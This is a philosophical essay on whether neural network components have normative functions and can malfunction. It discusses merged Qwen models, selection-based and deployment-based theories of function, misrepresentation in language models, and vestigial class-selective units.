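# Whether edited, merged and copied neural networks have functions and can malfunction

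## Functions, malfunctions and the ways a network can be made

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. A training process usually sets the weights, but people also change them by hand, average the weights of several networks into a new one, copy them between machines and occasionally write them from scratch. Researchers describe the parts of a network by the jobs they do. For example, one part detects edges in a picture, and another keeps track of the subject of a sentence. A part malfunctions when it fails at its job. It is less clear what gives a part its job, particularly when nobody trained the network in its current form.

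Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, built one such network from two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model whose weights anyone can download. The two versions share a base model, but one specialises in mathematics and the other in code. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, the mathematics version scores 84.4 per cent and the code version 81.8. Lee and colleagues averaged the two versions' weight changes from the base model and added half of that average back to the base. The resulting network scores 22.0 per cent. When they added the whole average, the network scored zero on the same test with different prompting. On HumanEval, a coding test, the half-strength merge scores 13.4 per cent, while the two original versions score 34.1 and 59.8.

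Nothing was wrong with either parent, and the arithmetic went as planned. We could call the merged network broken, since it fails at problems that both its parents could solve. We could also call it simply a poor network, since no process ever fitted its particular weights to any task and so there was nothing it was supposed to do. The scores are consistent with both descriptions. Blaming the averaging procedure does not help us choose between them, because *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) traces such collapses mainly to incompatible tasks and finds no significant effect of the merging method. Most merges do not collapse. Of the twenty-two that Lee and colleagues examined, fifteen stayed within a point of the base model or beat it. If merged networks have no functions, then those fifteen have none either, however well their parts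 work.

### Weights, training and components

A network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. A unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and switches on when the total exceeds 1.5. If both weights are 1, it switches on only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". If both weights are 2, a single input of 1 is enough, so it computes "or". The number a unit passes on for a given input is its activation. In a finished network, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with the input.

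A large language model has billions of weights, too many for anyone to choose one at a time, so training sets them. Training generally starts from random values. The network receives an example, a formula called the objective measures how far its output is from the target, and an algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This repeats with more examples, and the sequence of updates is the network's training history.

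Developers usually train networks in stages. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives the example of BERT, a language model pre-trained on a large body of text to guess hidden words and to judge whether one sentence followed another. A developer can then fine-tune BERT by training it further on a narrower task, such as sorting grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The two stages have different objectives, which matters to anyone trying to infer a component's function from its training.

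The most obvious parts of a network are single units and attention heads, the pieces of a language model that carry information from one word to another. But Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that these structural pieces often don't correspond to any one role. The same unit may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for directions in activation space, which are patterns of activation spread across many units, and for circuits, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines as the smallest subnetworks responsible for a given task. A component is any part of a network to which someone might ascribe a job, so all of these are components, and so is a set of weights. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to divide up a network, and think the best division depends on what the researcher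 wants to explain.

### Three senses of "function"

In mathematics, a function is a mapping that pairs each input with an output. Yetman (2025) remarks in *Representation in large language models* that neural networks are functions in this sense. Bad networks are too, and a mapping cannot go wrong. The merged network that scores 22.0 computes its own mapping without error, and changing one of its weights usually produces a different mapping rather than a bad performance of the old one.

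The other two senses are easier to see in a heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. A component's causal role is what it contributes to something the whole system does. The heart's causal role is to pump if we are explaining how blood circulates, and to thump if we are explaining the noise a doctor hears through a stethoscope. Neither explanation implies that the heart ought to do anything.

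A heart that has stopped no longer contributes pumping to anything, but it is still supposed to pump, so its stopping is a failure. It has also stopped making a sound, but that is not a further failure, because hearts are not supposed to make a sound. What a component is supposed to do is its normative function, which it can have while failing to perform it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, this is impossible for causal roles if they are dispositions that the part actually has, because nothing can have the disposition to pump and lack it at the same time. Some defenders of causal roles reply that a part works abnormally when it is statistically unusual for its kind. Others reply that biology does not need a naturalistic notion of malfunction.

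Most philosophers who call functions "normative" mean only that something with a function can malfunction. They take claims about functions to be descriptions, which imply nothing about what anyone ought to do. For example, a component whose function is to help write malicious software malfunctions when it fails to help, even though that failure may be a good thing.

Experiments on networks mostly establish causal roles. A researcher switches off an attention head, sees which answers change and concludes that the head contributed to them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists forming hypotheses about the functional roles of components as one step in taking a network apart. Such experiments can confirm a hypothesis about what a component does, but showing that the component is supposed to do it also requires an account of where that norm comes from.

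### What malfunction is not

Malfunction is failure to perform a normative function, so a low test score does not by itself establish a malfunction. The mathematics version of Qwen gets 34.1 on HumanEval where the code version gets 59.8, and hardly anyone would call the mathematics version defective for that reason. Inferring a malfunction from a low score requires the further premise that the network, or some component of it, was supposed to do what the test measures. A malfunction also does not always lower a score, because other components can make up for the one that fails, much as a person may live for years on one working kidney without noticing that the other has failed.

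A thing can also be very good at doing something nobody wanted. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) discuss a program that should compute factorials, so that 4 gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. If the program mistakenly adds where it should multiply, it returns 11 for 4 every time, on any sound computer. They argue that in such a case the design is wrong, but the software works correctly for the design it actually has. They conclude that software, unlike a screwdriver, can never fail in the plain sense of not doing what it is supposed to do. In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) challenge that conclusion. Whoever is right, the factorial case shows why "it gives the wrong answer" is an incomplete complaint, since 11 is wrong by the specification but right by the code.

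A theory of functions has to explain why an accidental benefit is not a function, and it should do so without denying that useful changes made on purpose can have functions. The sound of a heart may lead a doctor to a leaking valve and so save a life, but making that sound is not a function of the heart. Similarly, a storage fault might corrupt one weight in a network and happen to change a single test answer from wrong to right. It would be odd to say that the corrupted weight now has the function of getting that answer right, or that an engineer who restores the old value has stopped it from performing its function.

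Philosophers define malfunction in slightly different ways. Karen Neander, whom Floridi and colleagues quote, holds that a biological part malfunctions when it *cannot* do what it was selected for. This excludes a sound part that fails only because conditions are bad. A broader definition counts any failure to perform as a malfunction. It suits networks better because ordinary use does not wear out their weights, and a network produces right and wrong answers with the same weights.

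### Misrepresentation

This bears directly on interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network does from what happens inside it, because many of its explanations take the form "this component represents that". Engineers often call any internal encoding a representation. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept this usage as useful but distinguish it from a stricter philosophical one. In the stricter sense, as Williams and colleagues put it, a representation is a component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) illustrates the difference with a rock and a thermometer. Both carry information about the temperature, since they get warmer in the sun, but only the thermometer can be wrong about it, because the rock doesn't have the function of representing temperature.

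According to Harding, a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about that property, if the network uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. The last criterion helps explain mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT, fine-tuned to judge grammar, rejects the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and that a researcher explains the error by saying that the network misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. The explanation may be false, but it makes sense only if some internal state can misrepresent a word's part of speech. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts the same three criteria and summarizes the last as "To be able to represent, you must be able to misrepresent."

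Correlation alone cannot explain how a network could misrepresent something. The forum dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* describes a hypothetical image network with an activation pattern that appears when the network is shown a horse, but also when it is shown a cow at night. Intuitively, the pattern stands for horses, and the network has mistaken the cow for one. But if a researcher takes the pattern to mean whatever activates it, then it stands for "horse, or cow at night", and the network has made no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren argue that methods which compare activation patterns across networks have the same problem, because they can show that two networks organise their inputs alike without showing what either one represents.

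Many philosophers explain misrepresentation in terms of functions. If the pattern has the function of indicating horses, it keeps that function when a cow sets it off, just as a stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood. Misrepresentation is then one kind of malfunction. Theories of this kind are called teleosemantic.

A commenter on the dialogue doubts this answer and thinks that predictions are enough. On this view, a network that takes the animal for a horse and predicts brown fur under a flashlight will turn out to be wrong, whatever anything was optimised for. That locates an error, but it seems to shift the question more than answer it, since one now has to say what makes some later state a prediction about fur. Yetman objects on different grounds. He leaves misrepresentation out of his conditions for being a representation because, he argues, accuracy and success don't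 always go together. A map of Toronto that gets only the highways right will serve a driver who keeps to them. This is a fair point against tying representation closely to success. But the example needs a standard by which the rest of the map is wrong, and one still has to explain where that standard comes from for a state inside a network.

One proposal in the dialogue is to ask what an activation pattern was optimised for in training, as well as what it does. This is hard to do for the merged Qwen network, because it was made by averaging its trained parents rather than by training.

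### Five kinds of network, three views

Five kinds of network put the question of function in different ways.

- A trained and untouched network has the weights that its training left it with.
- A copied network has the same weights as another, number for number, because someone duplicated them. The training that shaped those weights took place in the original.
- A hand-built network never had any training. A person wrote its weights, or a compiler derived them from an ordinary program. The "and" unit described earlier is about the smallest example possible.
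- An edited network is a trained one in which someone has deliberately changed chosen weights, to values set by hand or calculated for the purpose. Further training on data does not count as a weight edit.
- A merged network, or merge, has weights calculated from those of two or more parents, for instance by averaging.

There are three main views of where the normative functions of components in these networks might come from. On the first, a component is supposed to have the effect for which training kept or strengthened it. This is a selection-based function, or an "etiological" one in the philosophical literature. On the second, a component's function depends on what people design, deploy or use the system to do, and on what the component contributes to that. These are deployment functions. On the third, what a component is supposed to do depends on how the network's parts are organised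 now, regardless of history or intention.

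## The view that training gives components their functions

Saying what a part is for often explains why it exists. "To pump blood" is a good answer to why people have hearts. It is also puzzling, because a heart has to exist before it can pump, and effects it has not yet had can't explain why it exists. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, credits the philosopher Larry Wright with a solution. On Wright's 1973 account, people have hearts now partly because earlier hearts pumped blood. A function is then a past effect that helps explain why the thing exists today.

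Ruth Millikan (1984) and Karen Neander (1991) developed this idea into the selected-effects theory, which uses natural selection as the explanation. A heart's function is to pump, not to thump, because only pumping helped animals survive and leave offspring with hearts. Millikan restricted such functions to members of "reproductively-established families", meaning roughly that a part must descend from earlier ones by something like copying. Neander later defended a similar restriction to lineages.

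These restrictions make trouble for learning, because a connection in the brain that survives a period of learning has not reproduced. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, therefore drop them. They hold that a trait's function is the effect that contributed, in the past, to its differential reproduction or to its differential persistence, meaning that it lasted when others in the same population did not. Applied to a network, their proposal comes to this. A component C has the selection-based function of doing E if:

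1. C did E at earlier stages of training;
2. doing E contributed to C's staying or growing stronger, while training weakened or removed other components;
3. C is in the network now partly for that reason.

The theory allows for malfunction because none of these conditions requires that C can do E today. C's training history determines whether it has the function, even if its present weights leave it unable to perform that function. Garson and Papineau cite tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movement in which the muscles cannot do what evolution selected them to do. The conditions also correctly exclude the storage fault that happens to correct one test answer. No update kept the corrupted weight because of that answer, so it fails the second condition.

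Shea starts from whole systems instead of their parts. An output F is a "stabilized function" of a system S if one of three processes has systematically stabilised the production of F. F may have contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems that produce it, contributed through learning to S's disposition to produce it, or, if S is an organism, contributed directly to keeping S alive. Networks are not organisms, so the relevant clause here is the one about learning. Shea intends it to cover near misses, where an outcome close to the target makes the target more likely next time. This matters for networks because they hardly ever hit their targets exactly in training.

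### One weight during training

The algorithm behind nearly all training is gradient descent. It applies the same rule to every weight w:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

L is the loss, the error that the objective measures. The gradient, ∂L/∂w, is the rate at which the loss rises as w increases. The learning rate, η, is a small number that sets the step size. The minus sign makes w move in the direction that lowers the loss.

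Suppose a small network has to score pictures for whether they show a boat. The target t is 1 for a boat and 0 for anything else. One unit, U, has activation a, and a connection of weight w carries it to the output, so that the score is s = w × a. If the loss is ½(t − s)², the rule becomes:

new w = w + η × (t − s) × a

Let w start at 0.2 and η be 0.1. The network receives a picture of a boat and U switches on, so a is 1. The score is 0.2, which is 0.8 too low, and the loss is 0.32. The rule raises w by 0.1 × 0.8 to 0.28, and on the same picture the loss would now be about 0.26. If U then switches on for a picture of a kitchen, the score is 0.28 too high, and w falls back to about 0.25. Pictures that don't switch U on don't change w. Over many pictures, w settles near the proportion of U's activations that coincide with a boat, which is 1 for a unit that switches on only for boats and 0 for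 one that switches on only for kitchens.

The connections leading into U change as well. Let a = v × x, where x is 1 when some pattern is present in the picture. The rule for v is:

new v = v + η × (t − s) × w × x

This includes w, the outgoing weight. If w is zero, U does not affect the score and v does not change. So training adjusts what U responds to only to the extent that U already affects the output, which is close to what the second condition requires.

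The rule for w itself fits less neatly. If w starts at exactly 0, U has contributed nothing, yet the first boat picture raises w to 0.1 because a larger weight would have lowered the loss. The change depends on what would help rather than on anything U has done. Shea argues against basing functions on what would help, because far too many effects would be useful in some circumstances or other. Defenders of the selection-based view should probably say that U has no function after that first step and acquires the function of raising the boat score over the following updates. By then U is reducing the error on boat pictures, and training would reverse the change if U were increasing it. If U later stays inactive when shown a boat, it malfunctions, at least if boats are what it is supposed to respond to.

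### Whether gradient descent selects anything

Natural selection operates on many rival organisms, but gradient descent adjusts a single network and no rival network dies out, so "selection" might seem to be only a metaphor here. In 2008 the philosopher Justine Kingsbury raised a similar objection to the idea that learning can create functions. She holds that selection requires reproduction as well as sorting. As Garson and Papineau report her objection, someone who accepts one of two hypotheses and discards the other has sorted them, but the accepted hypothesis has not reproduced.

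Garson and Papineau reply that it is arbitrary to require reproduction. They imagine a rat in a place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One neuron responds to red, another to blue, and both connect to a third neuron that makes the rat eat. Eating red things brings food and eating blue things brings nothing, so the red connection survives and the blue one disappears. The surviving connection has the function of causing feeding because it survived by causing feeding. They do not use the easier reply that a successful connection produces "copies" of itself, because a woman whose first child makes her so happy that she has a second has not copied the first.

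This answer doesn't require reproduction, but it does require a population of competitors. A network contains one, because all the units that feed an output share the same error. For example, the boat network could have a second unit, V, that switches on at random for half of all pictures, while U switches on for exactly the boats. Both weights start at 0.2, and half the pictures show boats. At first both weights tend to rise, because the score on boat pictures is much too low and any unit that raises it helps somewhat. As U's weight grows, less error remains for V to correct on boat pictures, but V still raises the score on kitchen pictures. V's weight then falls towards zero because U does the job better, which seems like competition in a fairly literal sense.

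*Can Swampmodels have Inner Representations?* compares training with natural selection as a process, with the objective in place of fitness and gradient descent in place of differential reproduction or retention. It then defends a rival to the view discussed here, arguing that the present pressure on a system matters and its past does not.

Another reply needs no competitors, because under Shea's clause about learning it is enough that feedback strengthened a disposition of the whole network. The two replies can lead to different conclusions about the same component. Engineers sometimes freeze one layer of a network at random values and train only the later layers, which learn to use the frozen layer's output. Training never kept or strengthened anything in the frozen layer, so the layer has no function by the three conditions above. But someone who starts from Shea's definition could give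 it a derivative function, because it contributes to an output that learning has stabilised. The selection-based view is thus less unified than its name suggests, and the difference between the replies matters for any component that training did not shape.

### Boats and water

Training history can show that a unit has a function without showing which one. For example, a network might be trained on 500 pictures of boats on water and 500 pictures of rooms with neither boats nor water. A unit that responds to boats and a unit that responds to water would have the same activation on every picture. The update rule uses only the activation, the score and the target, so both units would receive identical updates, and either one's weight would approach 1.

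After training, someone shows the network a lake with no boats. The unit switches on and the network answers "boat". The unit has malfunctioned if its function is to respond to boats, but if its function is to respond to water, it has worked correctly and the mistake lies elsewhere. When the network is shown a boat on a trailer in a driveway, the unit stays off, which is again a malfunction if its function is to respond to boats and correct if its function is to respond to water.

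In real collections of pictures, boats and water don't always appear together. Suppose 5 of the 500 boats stand in dry dock, and 5 of the other 500 pictures show empty lakes. The water unit now switches on 500 times, 495 of them for boats, and its weight settles near 0.99 instead of 1. The two histories are no longer identical, and the five lakes counted against responding to water. But it would be strange if a difference of one hundredth turned a unit that has responded to water all along into a unit for boats.

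Philosophers have argued about the same problem in animals. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe Neander's example of toads, whose perceptual states respond to small, dark, moving objects. Evolution favoured those states because they helped toads catch flies. Neander concludes that the states represent small, dark, moving things, since that is what they respond to. Millikan and others look instead at what must be present for the resulting behaviour to succeed. Garson and Papineau, who leave the dispute open, explain that in the case of the rat, Neander would say that the surviving connection represents red things and Millikan would say that it represents edible ones.

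In the picture network, Neander's approach favours water as what the unit is supposed to detect, because that is the property it responded to. Millikan's favours boats, because the answer "boat" is correct only if there is one. An engineer would add more pictures of empty lakes to the training data in either case, but the explanation of the error differs. On Millikan's approach the component is faulty, while on Neander's the component works properly and the network relies on it for the wrong thing. One could try to decide between the two by asking what the people who labelled the pictures meant by "boat", but that would draw on the view that functions come from design and use.

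### Language models

Goldstein and Levinstein apply the theory to language models with little adjustment. They treat training as a form of artificial selection, in which the function of a configuration of weights depends on how it helps minimise the loss. This is part of their wider argument that the models' activations represent the world.

The difficulty is that the loss in pre-training measures only how well the model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Weights that help a model continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris" have the function of helping with that prediction. This leaves open whether anything in the model has the function of keeping track of France. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière 2023, final version 2026) addresses this question by distinguishing proximate from ultimate functions. The proximate function of a language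 model is to predict the next token. An ultimate function is something the model achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing a real state of affairs accurately.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns fine-tuning. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the more truthful one in each pair. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the preferred answers more probable and the others less so. Training keeps internal states that carry information about the world because they help produce the preferred answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives those states the function of carrying that information. The states can have this function even if the model often gets things wrong, just as a component can often malfunction and still have its function.

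They argue more cautiously that pre-training is sometimes enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a network that tracks the situation can predict text more efficiently than one that memorises wordings. Their example is Othello-GPT, which researchers trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Other researchers found directions in its activation space that encode whether each square is "mine", "yours" or empty. When they changed a square's encoding from "yours" to "mine", the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

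That experiment is good evidence of a causal role, but weaker evidence that the network has a function directed at something beyond the text, because every fact about the board follows from the list of moves. Tracking the board and tracking the structure of the list go together in every game, as boats and water do in the first set of pictures. Goldstein and Levinstein, who also discuss Othello-GPT, describe the rules of such games as essentially a kind of language, in which some moves are grammatical and others are not.

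Grindrod (2024) rejects both routes in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, replying to an earlier version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper. He imagines a model that learns from text in a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. The model would presumably predict the next word very well, so he concludes that success at prediction does not require functions that involve the world. He also finds it odd that fine-tuning, a relatively marginal procedure, should determine whether a model has meaningful internal states, when pre-training accounts for most of what makes the models impressive.

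The thought experiment is the better of these two arguments, though it shows only that pre-training need not produce functions directed at the world, and ordinary text does refer to things. The point about fine-tuning seems weak. Whether a process gives a component a function depends on why the component stayed or grew stronger, and a short process can provide such a reason as well as a long one. In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière also note that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what language models can do. Grindrod still argues that the models' words have meaning because they belong to a language that already exists, and he uses Millikan's theory of linguistic meaning to explain how.

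Another objection is that fine-tuning does select for something, but not for truth. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the activations of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words appear together, and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their ratings of answers. Cojocariu (2026) similarly objects in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that the connection between a language model's selection history and the world comes from human raters. He thinks the theory became credible through its application to creatures without language, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, and that it is no longer convincing when the standard of success is linguistic.

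Belief and truth are related here as water and boats were. Suppose raters judge 100 pairs of answers and prefer the true answer in 97, but a common misconception leads them to prefer the false one in the other three. An internal state that tracked what the raters believe would have helped to produce the preferred answer in all 100 cases, while one that tracked the facts would have helped in only 97. If the cases where belief and fact differ determine the function, then the function is to track belief. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer, with Millikan, that an accurate answer succeeds only if the world is as it describes. But training measured success by the raters' approval, so the objection has force wherever ratings are the only feedback.

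It has less force for other kinds of training. For example, a developer can reward a model when a program it has written passes a test, so the reward doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière cite recent robot models trained on a combination of images, language and records of movement. They think training stabilises some of these models' internal states because those states help the robot choose actions that change the world in a certain way.

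Everyone in this dispute could accept that training gives components functions of some kind. They disagree about whether those functions concern only text or also the world. A component that training strengthened because it helped to predict words can malfunction by failing to help predict them, whether or not it also represents anything in the world.

### Units left over from early training

The history of a network can also explain features that look pointless in the finished model. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should ask why a model developed a behaviour as well as how the finished model produces it. One of their examples is class-selective units in image classifiers, which respond strongly to pictures of one category, such as goldfish, and weakly to all others. These units appealed to interpretability researchers because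 each seems to have an obvious job.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need selective units. They added a term to the loss that penalised selectivity, so training made units less selective. In ResNet18, a mid-sized image classifier, this raised accuracy on the Tiny ImageNet dataset by over 2 per cent. In ResNet20, on the simpler CIFAR10 dataset, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy. Cutting it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2 per cent. When they rewarded selectivity instead, accuracy fell in every network and on every dataset.

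This leaves it unclear why selective units appear at all. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) looked for the answer by studying networks during training. They trained ten copies of a larger classifier, ResNet-50, from different random starting weights. Each copy trained for 90 epochs, or complete passes through ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To measure a unit's selectivity, they took the difference between its average activation for the category that activates it most and its average for all other categories, then divided by the sum of the two averages. A unit that averages 0.9 for goldfish and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8, and one that responds to all categories alike scores 0.

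Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. Over the next few epochs, it fell and levelled off in the first three of the network's four blocks of layers, but stayed high in the last. Ranadive and colleagues also silenced units, starting with the most selective, at different stages of training. In the early and middle blocks, this generally reduced accuracy more in the early epochs than later, though the pattern was less clear in one of the blocks.

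They then penalised selectivity in those blocks from different points onwards. With a strong penalty from the very start, the network learned much worse. With the same penalty from the fifth epoch onwards, it did almost as well as a network without one, and starting as early as the first epoch also made little difference. When they lifted the early penalty after a few epochs, the network took more than 20 further epochs to recover. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective units in the early and middle layers of a finished network are vestiges of a brief period in which they mattered. They do not know how the units help, and they tested only ResNet-family networks on ImageNet.

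Biderman and colleagues summarise this work as showing that selective units damage performance and that the later study explained why. That slightly overstates the findings. Leavitt and Morcos found that less selectivity helped in one case and made no difference in another, and that removing nearly all of it did some harm. Ranadive and colleagues found that silencing randomly chosen units in the early and middle blocks always hurt performance more than silencing the selective ones, even in the early epochs. So the selective units in those blocks were only modestly important at first, and became less so.

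If early training gave these units a function, it was to help sort the pictures at the time. The damage done by silencing the units early on is better evidence for this function than the finding that penalising selectivity from the start spoils later learning. Gradient descent responds only to the present loss, so a benefit that arrives in the tenth epoch cannot cause it to strengthen a unit in the first. The units' contribution to later learning would be a useful side effect, like the heart sound that helps a doctor detect a leaking valve.

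By the three conditions, the leftover units might still have that function, since training once strengthened them for an effect and they are still there partly as a result. They would then be malfunctioning in every finished ResNet, including those that work well. It is more plausible that they have lost their function, as the human appendix may have lost its role in digestion. For such cases, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that only recent selection counts, and Shea adopts a version that includes recent learning. For a network, the second condition would then also require that training continued to support the component until fairly late.

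It is hard to say how late in training a component's function is settled. Induction heads are attention heads that continue a sequence by copying what followed the same item earlier in the text. They form abruptly near the start of a language model's training. Biderman and colleagues cite work that links their appearance to a jump in the model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. They also cite later work in which models relied less on these heads for a task as they memorised it in their weights. An induction head may therefore keep its function for some tasks while losing it for others. Someone who has only the final weights can disable the head and measure what it contributes now, but needs saved copies from earlier in training to find out what strengthened it.

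## The view that design and use give components their functions

A can opener is for opening cans because somebody made it to do that and people use it that way. Its owner can know what it is for without records of its past. Neural networks are also artefacts, in the sense that people make them intentionally and for a purpose, so perhaps their functions come from design and use too.

### Designers' intentions and use plans

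Neander explains the functions of hearts by natural selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, she thinks that a designer gives an artefact its function by selecting it for an effect that the designer believes or hopes it will have. The artefact has this function at once, even if no earlier artefact had the effect. Someone who knocks in a nail with the heel of a shoe gives the heel a function in the same way. Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, describes a wider family of views, on which an artefact is whatever its original author intended it to be.

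Hope seems too weak a basis for a function, because people hope for all sorts of things. The philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas instead base functions on use plans, which are, roughly, ways of using an object to reach a goal. The designer works out the plan and needs a justification for thinking it will succeed, which takes some knowledge of what the object can physically do. The designer then passes the plan to users, who pass it to other users. For a translation network, the plan might be to paste in a text, choose a language and read the result. The designer would justify the plan with test scores and communicate it in the manual.

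Suppose a company sells a network for detecting lies from the sound of a voice, but the sound turns out to carry no information about lying. On Neander's account, the network is for detecting lies and never succeeds. On Houkes and Vermaas's account, it is doubtful that the network has that function, because the company had no good reason to expect the plan to work. Röhl and Jansen (2014), in *Why functions are not special dispositions*, discuss the tension between allowing for things that fail permanently and requiring a thing's physical structure to support its function, both of which a theory of functions should do. They report that Houkes and Vermaas resolve this tension partly by assuming that designers and users are too rational to ascribe unsupported functions, but that assumption seems optimistic for people who sell software.

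### Failed prototypes

A failed first prototype seems to be the hardest case for explaining function without appealing to intentions. Suppose an inventor builds a can opener with an entirely new mechanism, and it only dents the can. It has no history of selection, because nobody ever reproduced anything like it for opening cans. Opening cans is not its causal role either, because it can't open them. Yet the inventor who takes it apart to see what went wrong surely thinks it was supposed to open the can.

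Philosophers who leave intentions out of their theories can deny that the prototype has a function or make an exception for it. Millikan has a more principled answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a chameleon. The animal may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has shown before. The shade's function is still to hide the chameleon, because it comes from a colour-changing mechanism that evolution selected for hiding chameleons. Similarly, Millikan holds that human intentions have the evolved function of bringing about what people intend, so the failed can opener derives its function from the inventor's intention. Selection remains part of the theory, but only the intention makes the new device a can opener and not something else.

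Failed prototypes are less of a problem for the selection-based view of networks. Training comes before release, so even the first network of its kind can have components that training strengthened for their effects. The problem returns when training fails. Suppose engineers design a new kind of network to translate speech, but the loss never falls and the network only produces noise. Training has not strengthened any component for a useful effect. The engineers will still say the network doesn't do what it was supposed to do, and their intentions explain why this is reasonable.

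### Hurshman's objection

Those intentions concern the network as a whole. The engineers want it to translate speech and have no opinion about what any particular unit should do. Hurshman bases an objection on this in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024). According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract that replies to it, Hurshman argues that the components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those components work.

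A designer might need beliefs about a component to give it a function. A clockmaker who intends a gear to turn the minute hand has some idea of the gear and of what it will do, but nobody has such an idea of a network's unit before training has shaped it. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) supports the point about networks, arguing that nobody can know which algorithm a network implements because the algorithm develops during training without anyone directing it.

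This is too strong as a general claim, since researchers have worked out what some components do. Engineers also plan a network's broad structure. For example, they designed attention heads to carry information from one word to another. But they did not decide which heads would continue repeated sequences, and interpretability researchers mostly study components with unplanned roles like this one.

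If an attention head lacks a function only because no one has the relevant beliefs about it, a researcher could supply those beliefs by discovering what the head does. The head might then acquire its function on the day of the discovery, which would be odd, because neither the network nor its use would have changed.

The objection may also apply too broadly. The philosopher Steven Vogel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that building anything involves "black boxes all the way down". Every maker relies on processes that they neither designed nor fully understand. A baker, for example, uses yeast without knowing which enzymes make the dough rise. A supporter of Hurshman could answer that the yeast has a function in baking and the enzymes have only a causal role, because the baker has beliefs only about the yeast. That answer is consistent, but it makes the functions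 of parts depend on how much the maker knows.

### Deployment functions

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes that intentions can give components functions indirectly. The definition has two steps:

1. A system has the deployment function of doing G if agents design, deploy or use it to do G.
2. A component has the deployment function of doing F if, by doing F, it contributes to the system's deployment function G.

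By the first step, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict the next token. The second step doesn't require anyone to have beliefs about the component. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) also works from the whole to the parts, and holds that judging whether a network fulfils its function requires taking the network apart to see what its components contribute.

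The main argument for the second step is an analogy with ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. In 2017, researchers traced this to minerals that form microscopic plates, which help the concrete resist fracture. The Romans could not have known about the plates. According to the abstract, the minerals nevertheless had the function of forming them, because this is how they contributed to the Romans' purpose in making the concrete.

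The example shows that a part can serve a purpose without anyone knowing how, but it less clearly supports this account over its rivals. Roman builders presumably kept using the recipe because their harbour walls lasted, and the walls lasted because of the plates, so a selection-based theory could give the minerals the same function. The two views differ only about the first wall, which the builders poured before they knew how long such concrete would last. Hurshman's supporters could also say that forming plates is merely the minerals' causal role. If one block cured badly and the plates never formed, a builder would call it bad concrete, but it would be a little strange to say that the minerals had malfunctioned.

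The author wants an account of functions to meet three requirements. It should be normative, so that components can fail as well as change their causal roles. It should also allow for misrepresentation and be relevant to the explanations that researchers want. Deployment functions are meant to be normative because the system is supposed to do G, so a component malfunctions if it fails to make its "characteristic contribution" to G. A component misrepresents if its function is to carry information about something and it fails to do so.

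If people use the picture network from the previous section to find boats, the unit that responds to water helps them. But the second step of the definition doesn't settle whether the unit helps by indicating boats or by indicating water. The same ambiguity arose for the unit's training.

The unit's contribution can also change while its weights stay the same. If someone connects the network to a harbour camera, every picture contains water, so the unit is always on and no longer helps to distinguish pictures. On this account, the unit seems to have lost its function because of the change in setting.

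### Components that never contributed

The definition omits the word "characteristic", so read strictly, it gives a function only to a component that contributes. A component that contributes nothing therefore has no function and cannot malfunction. The causal-role view had the same problem with the stopped heart.

Occasional failures pose little difficulty. If a unit helps with 990 pictures out of 1,000, its usual contribution can set the standard for the other ten. If a storage fault disabled the unit last week, its contribution before then can set the standard. This second answer appeals to the history of the network's use, not its training. Neither answer works for a component that was defective from the start.

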